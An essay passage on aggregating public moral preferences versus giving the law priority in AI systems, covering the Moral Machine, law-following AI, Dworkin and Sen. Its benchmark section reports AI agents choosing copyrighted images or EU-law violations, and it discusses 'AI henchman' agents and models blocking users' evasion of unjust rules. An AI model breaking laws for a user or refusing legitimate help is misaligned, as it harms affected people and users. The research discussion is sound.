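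One advantage of averaging is that it respects unanimity. If every voter's own weights favour x over z, the averaged weights must too, because the average of positive numbers is positive. The usual way of training language models on human feedback doesn't guarantee this, because it fits a single function to everyone's pooled comparisons without modelling individuals first. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the pooled function is linear, it can rank one option above another even though every voter prefers the other. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous pair wrong. The pooled function can also contradict the majority, as the average of the three voters did.

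In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace the trouble partly to an assumption that annotators are interchangeable, so that their conflicting answers are noisy reports of one shared view. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats it as obvious that a final ranking should agree with both unanimous and majority preferences. Ge and colleagues designed a linear rule, based on Copeland's, that satisfies formal versions of both requirements. A defender of aggregated judgements could adopt such a rule, so the flaws of the 2017 average don't refute the general view.

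### How well the system learns what people think

To test the learning step, Noothigattu and colleagues gave 20 simulated voters ten weights each, one for each feature, and generated comparisons from those weights. They then checked whether the learned weights produced the same winner among five options as the true ones. The winners matched 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. With 20 features instead of ten, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%.

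Real visitors to the Moral Machine gave about 14 answers each, which is too few to determine a person's 23 weights in the model, since many different sets of weights will usually fit all 14 answers perfectly. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their voter models may not be truly accurate. They could not repeat the simulation test on the real data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would choose as a group.

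The model by Kim and colleagues addresses the shortage of answers. They assume that people in a group, such as a country, tend to have similar values, and that individual weights vary around a group norm:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here wᵢ holds one person's weights, w_g holds the group's average weights, and Σ_g describes how much weights vary within the group and which ones tend to rise together. Someone who values infants highly probably also values pregnant women highly, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. This hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the individual and group weights at the same time, using the group norm as a prior, the starting estimate that each person's answers then adjust.

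Suppose a person's few answers suggest a weight of 0.3 for being a child, while the group's average is 1.5. If both sources are equally informative, the model estimates the person's weight at roughly 0.9. As the person answers more questions, the estimate moves towards the weight their own answers suggest.

Kim and colleagues trained the model on eight answers per person and tested it on five more. Its predictions kept improving as they increased the number of respondents from 4 to 128, because each new person's answers gave the model information about the rest of the group. A rival model that treated every person separately did not improve. In a separate analysis of 1,727 American respondents, people took longer over dilemmas in which the model assigned the two options similar utilities. This suggests that the gaps in utility correspond to how hard people found the choices.

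This method makes large-scale aggregation feasible, but it weakens the claim that each person has an individual vote. If somebody with unusual views answers only eight questions, their model will partly reflect their compatriots' opinions. The researcher also decides which group the person belongs to.

The linear form is another limit. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, compared simple additive models with a neural network on 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions about pedestrians. The additive models did better with little data, but the network overtook them as the data grew, so people's choices contain patterns that a plain sum misses. One is an effect the researchers call "age of responsibility". A linear function with a single weight for illegal crossing must penalise a child and an adult equally, unless the designer adds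 a feature that treats them differently. Adding features for how the two groups of pedestrians differed, such as in age or sex, closed much of the gap between the additive models and the network.

Better data can reduce many of these problems. Some of the same researchers applied the approach to 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible recipients of a donation. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted roughly 90% of their choices. A well-designed system can therefore learn fairly accurately what a small, informed group thinks. This does not settle whether the system's conclusions should decide anything, but defenders offer four arguments that they should.

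### No agreed moral truth

Noothigattu and colleagues start from the fact that centuries of moral philosophy have not produced principles that a programmer could write down. They argue that if the true principles are unavailable, a machine can use an approximation "as agreed upon by society", a phrase they borrow from earlier work on fairness in machine learning.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that anyone should aggregate opinions, but two further premises make the argument much stronger. The first is that the car will do something whether or not anyone adopts a rule, and without one, whoever wrote the control software decides what it does. The second is that if nobody can show that their moral view is correct, nobody has a special claim to impose it on others. Aggregation then has an advantage over an engineer's private judgement, because it aims to give everyone's answers equal standing.

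The lack of an agreed moral truth is a reason to settle disagreements by a fair procedure. This is a strong argument against letting engineers decide, but a much weaker one against a parliament, which also has procedures for settling moral disagreement among equals. Elections are open to the citizens of the country concerned, while the Moral Machine collected answers from whoever visited the website. Legislators also debate proposals and are accountable for the results. Treating everyone equally isn't enough to justify a survey, since a lottery would do that too. The argument therefore doesn't favour a survey over an existing democratic procedure. It supports using a learned function as a default where the law provides no rule, or as a tie-breaker among lawful options, but not to override a statute.

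The premise of equal standing also has implications that the 2017 system doesn't accommodate. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that affected people should have a say throughout development, including over whether to build a system at all and what it should aim for. Visitors to the Moral Machine could only choose between outcomes that researchers had described in terms of gender, fitness and profession. Freedman and colleagues gave participants a little more control. Before asking anyone to compare patients, they asked which characteristics were acceptable grounds for priority. Most people rejected race, and the later comparisons used only accepted characteristics.

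### Experts disagree too

Defenders of aggregation argue that asking specialists in ethics and law instead of the public would not settle the matter, because specialists also disagree and the result would depend on who sat on the panel. Germany's Ethics Commission, for example, could not agree on when a self-driving car may save the greater number of people.

The Commission did adopt a rule on age, however, and its failure to agree on numbers is no reason to reopen that question. Disagreement among experts means at most that they cannot claim to settle a matter alone. It does not show that the public's answer is any better.

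The argument is therefore strongest on whether to save the greater number, where experts are divided, the vehicle rules don't settle the question, and the public has a strong preference. A learned function could give a parliament useful evidence, and perhaps serve as a default until parliament decides. In Germany, even the case for a default is open to challenge, because most legal scholars there think the constitution already forbids offsetting lives against each other.

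### Whether errors cancel out

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that an aggregated system could be morally better than any individual, because people's idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out. This is the only one of the four arguments in which the aggregate has some wisdom, beyond being fair or convenient.

The mathematical case for aggregation goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is only 40%, that falls to about 2%. Aggregation helps only if people are more often right than wrong and make their mistakes independently.

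Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from hasty or poorly informed visitors to cancel out. One result in the Moral Machine data partly supports them. In one dilemma, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and the alternative was to kill a dog and three cats. More than 99% of the 649 recorded responses had the car kill the people. Agrawal and colleagues treat this result as noise. Both their additive model and their neural network, trained on many kinds of dilemma, predicted that respondents would save the people. Pooling evidence across dilemmas can therefore correct an odd result in one. But independent slips would be unlikely to make nearly all the responses wrong in the same direction, so if the result was an error, something other than ordinary carelessness must have affected that dilemma.

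Deliberate manipulation is one way errors can become correlated. Fioravanti and colleagues leave open whether people could gain by misreporting their preferences or voting several times, and note that few rules prevent such manipulation in general.

Shared prejudice is a more serious problem. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) lists ignorance, confusion and bias among the sources of error in moral judgement. Ignorance and confusion may push different people in different directions, but people in the same society often have the same biases. Awad and colleagues found that respondents from countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to save people of high status. This correlation doesn't prove that inequality causes the preference, or that the preference is mistaken. But if it is a prejudice, a larger sample from the same societies will measure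 it more precisely without correcting it.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that no moral truth is available, since a judgement can only be mistaken if there is something to be mistaken about. The two are compatible if a moral truth exists but nobody can demonstrate it. Defenders then need some reason to believe that people are right more often than wrong, even though they cannot check the answers. Ge and colleagues reject the idea of a common truth for questions on which people differ because of their values. Voters A and C, for example, may disagree about how much more a child's life should count. If neither is mistaken, the average of their weights is no closer to the truth than either weight.

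A more defensible version of the argument measures error against each person's own considered view. People misclick, misread pictures and answer in a hurry, and averaging can remove much of the resulting error without any assumption about moral truth. The function then describes more accurately what the respondents believe. This makes it better evidence for lawmakers, and a better default or tie-breaker where there is already some reason to use one, but gives it no more authority.

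### People must accept the machines they live with

Awad and colleagues argue that it would be useless for ethicists to agree on rules that citizens rejected, because people would then refuse to buy self-driving cars or tolerate them on the roads. If the cars would prevent many crashes, that refusal would lead to more deaths. A slightly worse rule that people accept could then do more good than a better one that keeps the cars off the road.

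This is a sound reason to find out what people think, but it concerns sociological legitimacy. The public might accept an unjust rule, for example because the victims belong to an unpopular group. Awad and colleagues themselves deny that public preferences should necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy".

Survey answers are also imperfect evidence of what people will accept in the future. Awad and colleagues point out that preferences may change once self-driving cars start killing identifiable people. They also think that buyers and the public need to understand where the cars' ethical principles came from. A person who chose to save the child in an online dilemma might still object if a manufacturer averaged such choices into a rule about whom to kill. To find out whether people would accept the rule, a government would have to ask them about the rule itself.

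Acceptance therefore mainly supports using a learned function as evidence. Awad and colleagues hoped that their results would lead governments to organise inclusive public consultations, which fits this role. Acceptance can also be a reason to choose a popular default over an unpopular one where the law permits both. A statute that departs from public opinion remains binding, although a legislature worried about acceptance may amend it.

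### A vote after the law

None of these arguments justifies a car that breaks the law because the public would like it to, and Noothigattu and colleagues, who designed the voting-based system, do not propose one. They apply the vote only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and "all legal constraints that may dictate what to do have also failed." They name adding legal and ethical principles as the most important next task. They argue that these principles wouldn't have to cover every situation, because the machine could use the public's choice whenever the principles gave no answer.

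The published proposal offers the learned function as a tie-breaker or a default, so critics who attack it as rule by opinion poll are attacking a stronger proposal. The system's designers even question whether gender and profession should play any part in deciding who lives. One of them, Ariel Procaccia, told The Outline that the system was "a proof of concept" and not ready for deployment. Freedman and colleagues would want to involve policymakers, doctors and patients before anyone adopted their tie-breaking scores.

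The modest proposal is most attractive in a case like the food charity. The charity is entitled to decide which food pantry receives a donation, and many pantries may be equally lawful choices. The judgements come from the people who give, deliver and receive the food, and asking them to help set the priorities takes no power from a legislature.

Even the modest version has a gap when applied to cars. The condition about legal constraints works for laws that determine what the car must do, such as a rule requiring it to save a person before a dog. Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics doesn't determine whom the car should hit. If the car must hit either a child or an older man, the 2017 proposal would therefore let the vote decide, and the weight for being a child would affect the outcome. The system would break the law despite using the vote only where the law hadn't selected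 an outcome, because its designers overlooked laws that exclude a reason for choosing.

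## The case for giving the law priority

People who give the law priority want machines to obey both laws that require a particular outcome and laws that forbid choosing for a particular reason, such as Germany's ban on weighing age. They think a society settles many of its moral disagreements by making laws, and that nobody should reopen those settlements by fitting a utility function to survey answers.

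Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, set out this view at length. By "legal alignment" they mean designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. They describe three pathways:

- legal rules as content: an AI system follows the rules that would bind a human doing the same task, whether or not those rules formally apply to machines;
- legal interpretation as a method: a system with an instruction to "respect privacy" works out what this means from precedents and from the instruction's purpose;
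- legal institutions as a model: an AI assistant that handles someone's money stays within the authority its user gave it and asks when its instructions are unclear, as the law sometimes requires of human agents.

### Why the law has a claim to decide

People who disagree about whether a child's life should count for more can still agree on what the statute is and who had the power to pass it. Kolt and colleagues see this as a major advantage of the law. They also value the public debate and accountability of a democratic legislature, and the reasons that judges and officials often have to give for their decisions.

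Disputes also test laws in ways lawmakers did not foresee. In Germany's dispute over triage, people with disabilities and doctors could each take their case to a court with the power to act on it. When a legislature amends a statute, the standard for a machine that follows the law changes at once, even if engineers may still have to update the machine, whereas a learned function keeps its old weights until somebody runs another survey.

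*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, starting from the problems that arise when companies choose an AI system's values. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and critics concluded that the company had built its employees' politics into its product. The paper argues that an AI system needs some constraint beyond its user's wishes, since users may want to commit crimes, and that in a republic the law has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values." People broadly agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning, but no court can settle disputes about ethics. O'Keefe also contributed to the paper on legal alignment, so the two papers do not support each other independently.

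Both works compare the law mainly with rules that companies write. A survey of millions of people is a stronger alternative, because it records the public's views directly and may be more up to date than an old statute. But it lacks most of what Kolt and colleagues value in the law. Respondents did not have to give reasons or answer objections. An older man who thinks a statute treats him unfairly can challenge it in court or campaign to change it, but if he objects to a weight averaged over 1.3 million people, he can complain only to the firm that installed it. The statute therefore has the stronger claim to authority, even when the survey produces the better answer.

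### What the machine should do

When a learned preference and a statute conflict, the machine should follow the statute. The designer first removes the options that the law forbids, then the features that the law forbids the machine to weigh, and then lets the function rank the remaining options. Under German law, a car that must hit either a child or an older man would ignore the public's preference for sparing the child. If the function rated the two outcomes equally on the remaining features, the car would need a lawful tie-breaker, such as staying on course.

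O'Keefe and colleagues call this kind of AI agent "law-following". It serves its user but refuses to break the law for them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is equally loyal but obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its user. An engineer could build a henchman by accident if the car's utility function accounts for the law only by counting the expected fine as a cost. The car would then break the law whenever the benefit exceeded the expected fine.

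An agent can give the law priority without obeying every rule to the letter. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and they would consider letting an agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal. Legislators often write rules without expecting perfect enforcement. Kolt and colleagues give the example of speeding in a medical emergency, which the public and lawmakers tacitly accept.

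Suppose the public would let a car cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room. If this flexibility lets the manufacturer decide that the line is a minor matter, the manufacturer regains some of the power that legal priority was supposed to take away. The best reply is that the law has its own exceptions, such as the defence of necessity, so a machine could depart from a rule where a court would accept the departure. That works for emergencies, but it leaves the designer without guidance on rules that people routinely break and the police ignore.

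Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound". Obeying the law is necessary for a safe and ethical system but not sufficient, because the law encodes only a small part of a community's values. Above that bound, designers can draw on other sources, including learned preferences. On this view, a learned function could serve as a default or a tie-breaker, provided that the law really doesn't address the question.

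Where the vehicle rules don't cover an issue, as Germany's don't cover jaywalking, a court would still consider related areas of law. A jaywalker's carelessness may reduce their compensation after a crash, but it does not make killing them more acceptable. A machine that reasoned by analogy might therefore reject the public's preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) argues that judicial reasoning and AI alignment share a structure. A judge finds a pattern in past cases and extends it to a new one, much as a language model finds patterns in its training data and extends them to a new prompt. Sometimes several extensions fit the past equally well, and the choice between them has to rest on values such as justice or fairness. Caputo concludes that theories about how judges should handle such cases can help the people who build AI systems.

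The analogy only partly fits learned preferences. A precedent comes with the judge's reasons, so a later judge can ask whether they apply to the new case. An answer on the Moral Machine records which option someone clicked, but not why. Even a model that reasoned as well as a judge would lack a judge's authority, which depends on appointment under the law and, usually, on the possibility of appeal.

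Where the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would decide. The prediction would have to exclude any plan to bribe the judge or hide evidence, and it would help little with legal questions that never reach a court. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, provide some evidence on how well models might do. They gave ten language models the facts and central legal question from each of 110 US Supreme Court cases that had both a majority opinion and a dissent. The models sided with the majority 91% of the time, but the Court had decided all of these cases by mid-2025, so the models may have remembered some outcomes.

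In each of those cases, justices who had read the same law reached opposite answers. When the models also received an unnamed profile of one justice's legal philosophy, they predicted that justice's answer 62% of the time. Without the profile they were right 50% of the time, because the test paired opposite answers to each question. Disputes that reach the Supreme Court are unusually hard, but a machine most needs guidance in hard cases. A designer who gives the law priority must still choose how the machine will interpret it, for instance by its wording or by its purpose.

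Relying on courts in this way could also concentrate power, because one judge's mistaken ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following machine at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges picked at random from around the country.

### Whether AI agents obey the law

Tests so far suggest that AI agents often break the law when nobody reminds them of it. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 models on choosing an image for a commercial website, a product such as a T-shirt, or a presentation to investors. The agents chose from 200 images. Half came from the US National Park Service and were free to use, and half were copyrighted stock photographs. A lawful image was always available, but the two halves looked alike, so an agent had to open a file's metadata to learn its legal status.

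The researchers varied the request and ran each combination of task and request 240 times per model. They also gave the tasks to 176 people without legal training. The table shows how often each group chose a copyrighted image. The ranges cover different tasks and, for the AI systems, different models. Proprietary models are available only through their developers' services, while anyone can download an open-weight model.

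| Request | People | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 33–40% | 38–44% | 45–50% |
| Reminder to respect copyright | 0–7% | 10–18% | 18–25% |
| Time pressure | 33–39% | 40–48% | 48–55% |
| Time pressure, and "don't worry about licenses" | 46–50% | 20–38% | 52–67% |

When the request didn't mention the law, the open-weight models did little better than an agent that ignored copyright and chose at random, which would pick a copyrighted image about half the time. In about 45 of the 100 violations that Hui and colleagues examined, the agent had never opened the metadata. When the user said not to worry about licences, people and open-weight models became less careful, but the proprietary models became more careful, perhaps because the word "licences" drew their attention to copyright.

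Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of law in *EU-Agent-Bench*. They wrote 60 innocent requests that an agent could carry out legally or illegally, and expanded them to 600. The requests covered data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. A program compared the agent's actions with a list of violations based on EU law. The best of seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally in 55% of the trials that counted, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38%. Adding the relevant EU legislation to Gemini's instructions made almost no difference.

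These results are less precise than they look because the researchers discarded trials in which the agent didn't use the necessary tool, leaving only about 30% in the worst category. Newer models have also replaced those tested in both studies. Still, a reminder helped greatly in one study, where the agent only had to read a copyright notice, while the text of a law barely helped in the other, where the agent had to work out how it applied.

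In both tests a lawful course was open, so the agent gave up little by obeying the law. A learned preference conflicts with a statute when obedience means giving up something the function values. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a test closer to that situation, in which completing the task conflicts with complying with regulations. Poor compliance by an agent does not weaken the law's claim to authority, and neither do the human violations in the copyright study. But a developer who promises a law-following machine has to demonstrate that it follows the law.

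### Harris's attack on the Moral Machine

The British philosopher John Harris used the law to attack the idea of surveying people about whom a car should kill. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), he dismissed the Moral Machine as "useless" and naive. Paulo and colleagues replied at length.

Harris relied on two English cases. In one, *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked sailors killed their comatose cabin boy for food to save themselves and a third man, and the court convicted them of murder. Harris concluded that necessity is no defence to murder, and that the Moral Machine's creators had simply assumed that a car may kill innocent people when it cannot avoid killing someone.

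The other case, *Re A*, concerned conjoined twins in Manchester who would both have died without an operation to separate them. The operation was certain to kill the weaker twin. The Court of Appeal allowed it in 2000 after long legal argument. Harris argues that the case shows how much care a mature democracy takes before imposing death on someone who has not consented, and that a few clicks on a website cannot replace that care.

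He also objected to treating the clicks as public morality, which in his view develops over centuries through history, art and personal experience. He compared the project to settling whether the world is flat by asking which answer people would like.

Paulo and colleagues reply that the law changes, and that in a democracy the public's preferences can legitimately help change it within constitutional limits. They also point out that some laws are immoral, so a preference is not wrong merely because acting on it would be illegal. To say otherwise is circular, since one could equally say that a law is wrong because it conflicts with people's moral preferences.

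The two cases also do not support a simple rule. *Re A* departed from the older precedent by permitting a killing out of necessity. German law, too, is more lenient than *Dudley and Stephens*. In a puzzle that goes back to the Greek philosopher Carneades, a drowning sailor pushes another man off a plank that can carry only one of them. Under German law the act is unlawful, but the sailor escapes punishment because the law cannot demand that he sacrifice himself. This excuse is of little use to a car manufacturer, because on the stricter reading of German law it covers only someone whose own life is at stake, and the programmer is in no danger.

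Paulo and colleagues also distinguish a sudden emergency from a general rule for a whole technology. Shipwrecks are rare, but people drive every day. If lawmakers keep a doctrine made for individual emergencies, they may accept avoidable deaths on the road so that the law remains "blameless".

The reply succeeds against Harris's claim that the survey was worthless, because lawmakers considering a new rule have good reason to find out what people think, including whether they disagree with the present law. But it doesn't show that a car may act on those preferences before the law changes, and Paulo and colleagues don't argue that it may. The charge of circularity doesn't undermine the law's priority either. The German car should ignore the preference for the young, even if that preference is morally right, because the car's manufacturer has no authority to override parliament.

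### Unjust laws and undemocratic states

Immoral laws are a bigger problem for legal priority than for Harris's opponents. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned AI system clearly would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. It is hard to disagree, but this is difficult to reconcile with treating law as a lower bound. If an ethical system must obey the law, a system that disobeys a law supporting slavery falls below that bound.

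Letting the machine refuse to act would not always fix this, because in some of the worst cases refusing also breaks the law. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, for example, commanded citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery.

Kolt and colleagues suggest instead aligning AI systems with the human rights in international law, even where domestic law violates them. This keeps the machine's standard within the law. This approach works best for rights that nearly every state has formally accepted, such as freedom from slavery. It is less useful for their example of a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it through politics, because human rights treaties leave governments wide discretion over taxation. Kolt and colleagues recognise that if machines decided for themselves which of these laws to obey, the law would no longer apply equally to everyone.

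Perfect obedience could also make unjust laws last longer. Civil disobedience has helped change such laws, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. People who want to resist such rules may increasingly depend on a machine that won't help them. No defender of legal priority has a full answer to this, though limiting strict obedience to the most important laws would reduce the problem.

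If a law is unjust, its authority does not transfer to a learned utility function. The respondents may share the prejudice behind the law, and even if they reject the law, their answers on a website do not repeal it. The case for disobeying it rests on the wrong it does to its victims.

The main argument for giving the law priority fails in undemocratic states, because the people had no say in making the law. Kolt and colleagues limit their claim about legitimacy to democracies under the rule of law, and O'Keefe and colleagues speak of republics. Some laws in undemocratic states still deserve obedience for other reasons. For example, a car should drive on the side of the road that a dictator's traffic code prescribes, because everyone else drives on that side.

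The problem is worse for machines that work for a government. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest there, because human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders and AI henchmen would not. But where the ruler makes the law, an order to imprison critics may be legal, and a law-following agent would carry it out. Restricting the claim to democracies avoids a false conclusion about such states, but gives no guidance to developers who sell to them.

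### Which law to follow

A car can usually follow the law of the place where it is driving, but a language model's developer, servers and user may be in three different countries, and its answer may affect someone in a fourth. Kolt and colleagues list all of these places as possible sources of the applicable law. Lawyers already have principles for choosing between legal systems, and a model could combine them with location data and an up-to-date collection of national laws.

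Those principles differ from country to country, but Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among them. If developers choose, they can pick the country whose rules suit them. Two countries may also impose incompatible duties, as when one requires a company to hand over data that the other requires it to keep private. Declining the task sometimes avoids the conflict. When it doesn't, and both laws come from legitimate parliaments, the idea that law settles moral disagreement gives no reason to prefer either.

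Legal priority works better for statutes that breach a constitution, because the law itself ranks constitutional rights above statutes. But it is unclear what to do before a court has ruled. If hospital software had followed Germany's triage rules in 2024, it would have applied provisions that the Constitutional Court struck down the next year, but it would have had no authority to ignore them before the judgment.

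German judges who believe that a statute they need to apply is unconstitutional must suspend the case and refer the question to the Constitutional Court. An AI system with time to spare could likewise stop and alert a human, but a car whose brakes have failed cannot, so its manufacturer and the regulator have to resolve any constitutional doubts before the car is approved. If they cannot, it is usually better for the car to follow the statute until a court rules, because a machine that set the statute aside on a guess about its constitutionality would exercise a power that even most German judges lack. The argument for waiting is weakest when the statute itself specifies whom to kill, because a later judgment cannot restore a life.

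## The case for rights that no majority can override

Suppose the German parliament repealed its ban on weighing personal characteristics and required self-driving cars to spare people of high social status. Anyone who gives the law priority could object only if the new statute broke a higher law. Defenders of moral rights would object even if no such law existed. They think some claims, such as a homeless pedestrian's claim to count for as much as an executive, bind everyone who takes part in a decision, whether by answering a survey, voting on a bill or programming a car.

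Defenders of this view agree that a majority's wish to override a right is not enough to justify overriding it, though they disagree about where rights come from and need not treat them as absolute. They therefore have to explain what is wrong with adding up what people want, since the sum seems to treat everyone alike.

### Preferences about how other people fare

Ronald Dworkin, who compared rights to trumps, offered an explanation in *The DeFunis Case*, a 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books about two applicants to American law schools. In the 1940s the University of Texas rejected a black applicant named Sweatt because it admitted only white students. In the 1970s the University of Washington rejected a Jewish applicant named DeFunis, although it would have admitted him with the same grades if he had been black.

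Dworkin thought that only Texas had violated a right, but he had to explain why, because Texas could have defended segregation by appealing to the general welfare. Law firms there would have lost business if they had hired black lawyers, and alumni might have donated less to an integrated university. Even an official without prejudice might have concluded that segregation satisfied more preferences than it frustrated.

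Dworkin thought that everyone has a right to "treatment as an equal", meaning that a decision-maker must give their interests the same concern as anyone else's. This does not entitle everyone to an equal share of everything. If two children have the same disease, and it is killing one but only making the other uncomfortable, a parent with a single dose of medicine does not show equal concern by tossing a coin.

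Adding up preferences seems to respect each person's right to be treated as an equal, since each counts, in Jeremy Bentham's phrase, "for one and none for more than one." Dworkin argued that it does so only when it is limited to personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities. External preferences concern how goods and opportunities go to others. Suppose many healthy citizens are racists and want scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than a black patient who needs it more. If officials count this wish, the black patient's chance of treatment depends on what other people think of him.

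Well-meaning external preferences also distort the total. If people who never swim vote for a new pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer has an admirer's vote as well as their own, while people who want a theatre have only their own votes.

A learned weight on social status has the same flaw. Moral Machine respondents spared the high-status characters roughly 67% of the time. In a hypothetical case, a car must hit either an executive or a homeless person, each of whom values their own survival at 10 points. A thousand onlookers each add a hundredth of a point for the person they would spare, and about 670 of them would spare the executive, in line with the Moral Machine result.

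| | Executive lives | Homeless person lives |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own wish to live | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 onlookers | 6.75 | 3.25 |
| Total | 16.75 | 13.25 |

The two pedestrians' own preferences balance out, so the homeless person dies because strangers think less of that person. With a million onlookers, the pedestrians' wishes would hardly affect the total. Moral Machine data records only onlookers' preferences, so a function fitted to it omits the pedestrians' wishes.

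If Dworkin's argument excluded every external preference, it would also exclude the public's wish to save more lives. But five people in a car's path have five personal preferences for survival and one person has only one, so a designer could justify saving the five without the survey, though nobody could justify saving the executive in this way.

Age is a harder case because a child usually stands to lose more years of life than an older man, which is a fact about the child's own interests. But as in the kidney survey, the answers don't show whether respondents considered this.

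Dworkin doubted that anyone could separate personal from external preferences where prejudice is strong. A white student's wish for white classmates concerns his own life, but it often depends on contempt for black people. Similarly, some respondents who spare a doctor may be thinking of the doctor's patients, while others may just admire the profession. Dworkin would probably accept the concern for patients, since he let law schools select for intelligence, arguing that able lawyers serve other people's interests. Since the answers mix the two motives, the designer would have to drop the extra weight given to doctors and argue separately that sparing them saves lives.

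In a letter the magazine printed, a lawyer named Winger objected that arguments for welfare programmes and charity also depend on external preferences. Dworkin's essay provides grounds for a reply. A hungry person's own wish for food counts in favour of a food programme, whatever taxpayers feel about it. Dworkin also recognised "ideal" arguments, which hold that a more equal society is more just even if its citizens prefer inequality. These arguments don't rely on counting preferences, so excluding external preferences does not affect them.

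Elections are a more difficult case for Dworkin, because voters also act on external preferences. If such preferences corrupt a survey, they presumably also corrupt a vote on capital punishment or animal welfare. Dworkin later argued that nobody can remove them from a ballot, so a constitution should prevent the majority from making the decisions they are most likely to corrupt. His argument therefore counts against some statutes as well as against learned utility functions.

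### Sen's paradox

A designer might hope to build an aggregator that respects everyone's rights and otherwise gives people what they want. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no aggregator can always do this. His theorem concerns three conditions:

- the aggregator accepts whatever preferences people happen to have;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, the aggregator does too (the Pareto principle);
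- at least two people each have some private matter on which their own preference decides.

No method that satisfies all three can always identify a best option. Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, a prude and a lewd. Their preferences are as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reads it |
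| Lewd | The prude reads it | The lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

In Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the prude would rather read the book himself than let the lewd man read it, and the lewd man enjoys corrupting the prude more than he would enjoy reading it himself.

The choice between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it concerns only the prude's own reading. He has a right to decide it, and he prefers nobody. The choice between the lewd reading it and nobody reading it belongs to the lewd, who prefers to read. Both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle requires the same ranking. Writing > for "ranks above", the aggregator must therefore hold that:

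prude reads > lewd reads > nobody reads > prude reads

Econlib describes this cycle as a paradox that "ties the liberal society in knots." Whichever option society picks, another one ranks above it.

A utility function cannot rank options in such a cycle, because that would require a number larger than itself. It must therefore violate a right or the Pareto principle whenever people have these preferences. Suppose each man gives his first choice 10 points, his second 6 and his third 0. The averages are 8 for the prude reading the book, 5 for nobody reading it and 3 for the lewd man reading it. The function selects the outcome in which the prude reads the book, although he has a right not to. It also ranks nobody reading the book above the lewd man reading it, which overrides his right to read it.

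Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences offers one way to resolve the conflict. The prude's wish to keep the book from the lewd is external, and so is the lewd's wish to corrupt the prude. If only their preferences about their own reading count, the lewd reads the book, the prude doesn't, and both rights are respected. But the aggregator then leaves out a preference both men share, which is that the prude read the book rather than the lewd.

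The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people may waive their rights. If the prude exercises his right not to read the book, the lewd will read it, which the prude likes even less, so he has reason to waive his right and read it himself. This satisfies the Pareto principle, but the prude has to waive the right himself. A machine that inferred the waiver from his preferences would be making a decision that is his by right.

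List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, found a version of the same conflict in the republican idea of freedom, which requires protection from other people's arbitrary power. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can persist even if people understand the same events differently.

The two rights in Sen's example are compatible without the Pareto principle, so his theorem doesn't show that rights are incoherent. Nor does it show that majorities should prevail over them. The cycle arises only when people care enough about other people's private choices, and many real sets of preferences never produce it. The theorem bears on a language model trained on public preferences about what other adults may read, because the model's designers need to decide in advance whether a shared preference can override an individual's choice. It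 has little to do with car crashes, since neither the child nor the older man has a private right to decide which of them dies.

### The hijacked-aircraft judgment

The right not to be killed for other people's benefit matters much more than the right to choose a novel. Germany's highest court has considered whether parliament could override it. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. After this and the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, which came into force in 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them.

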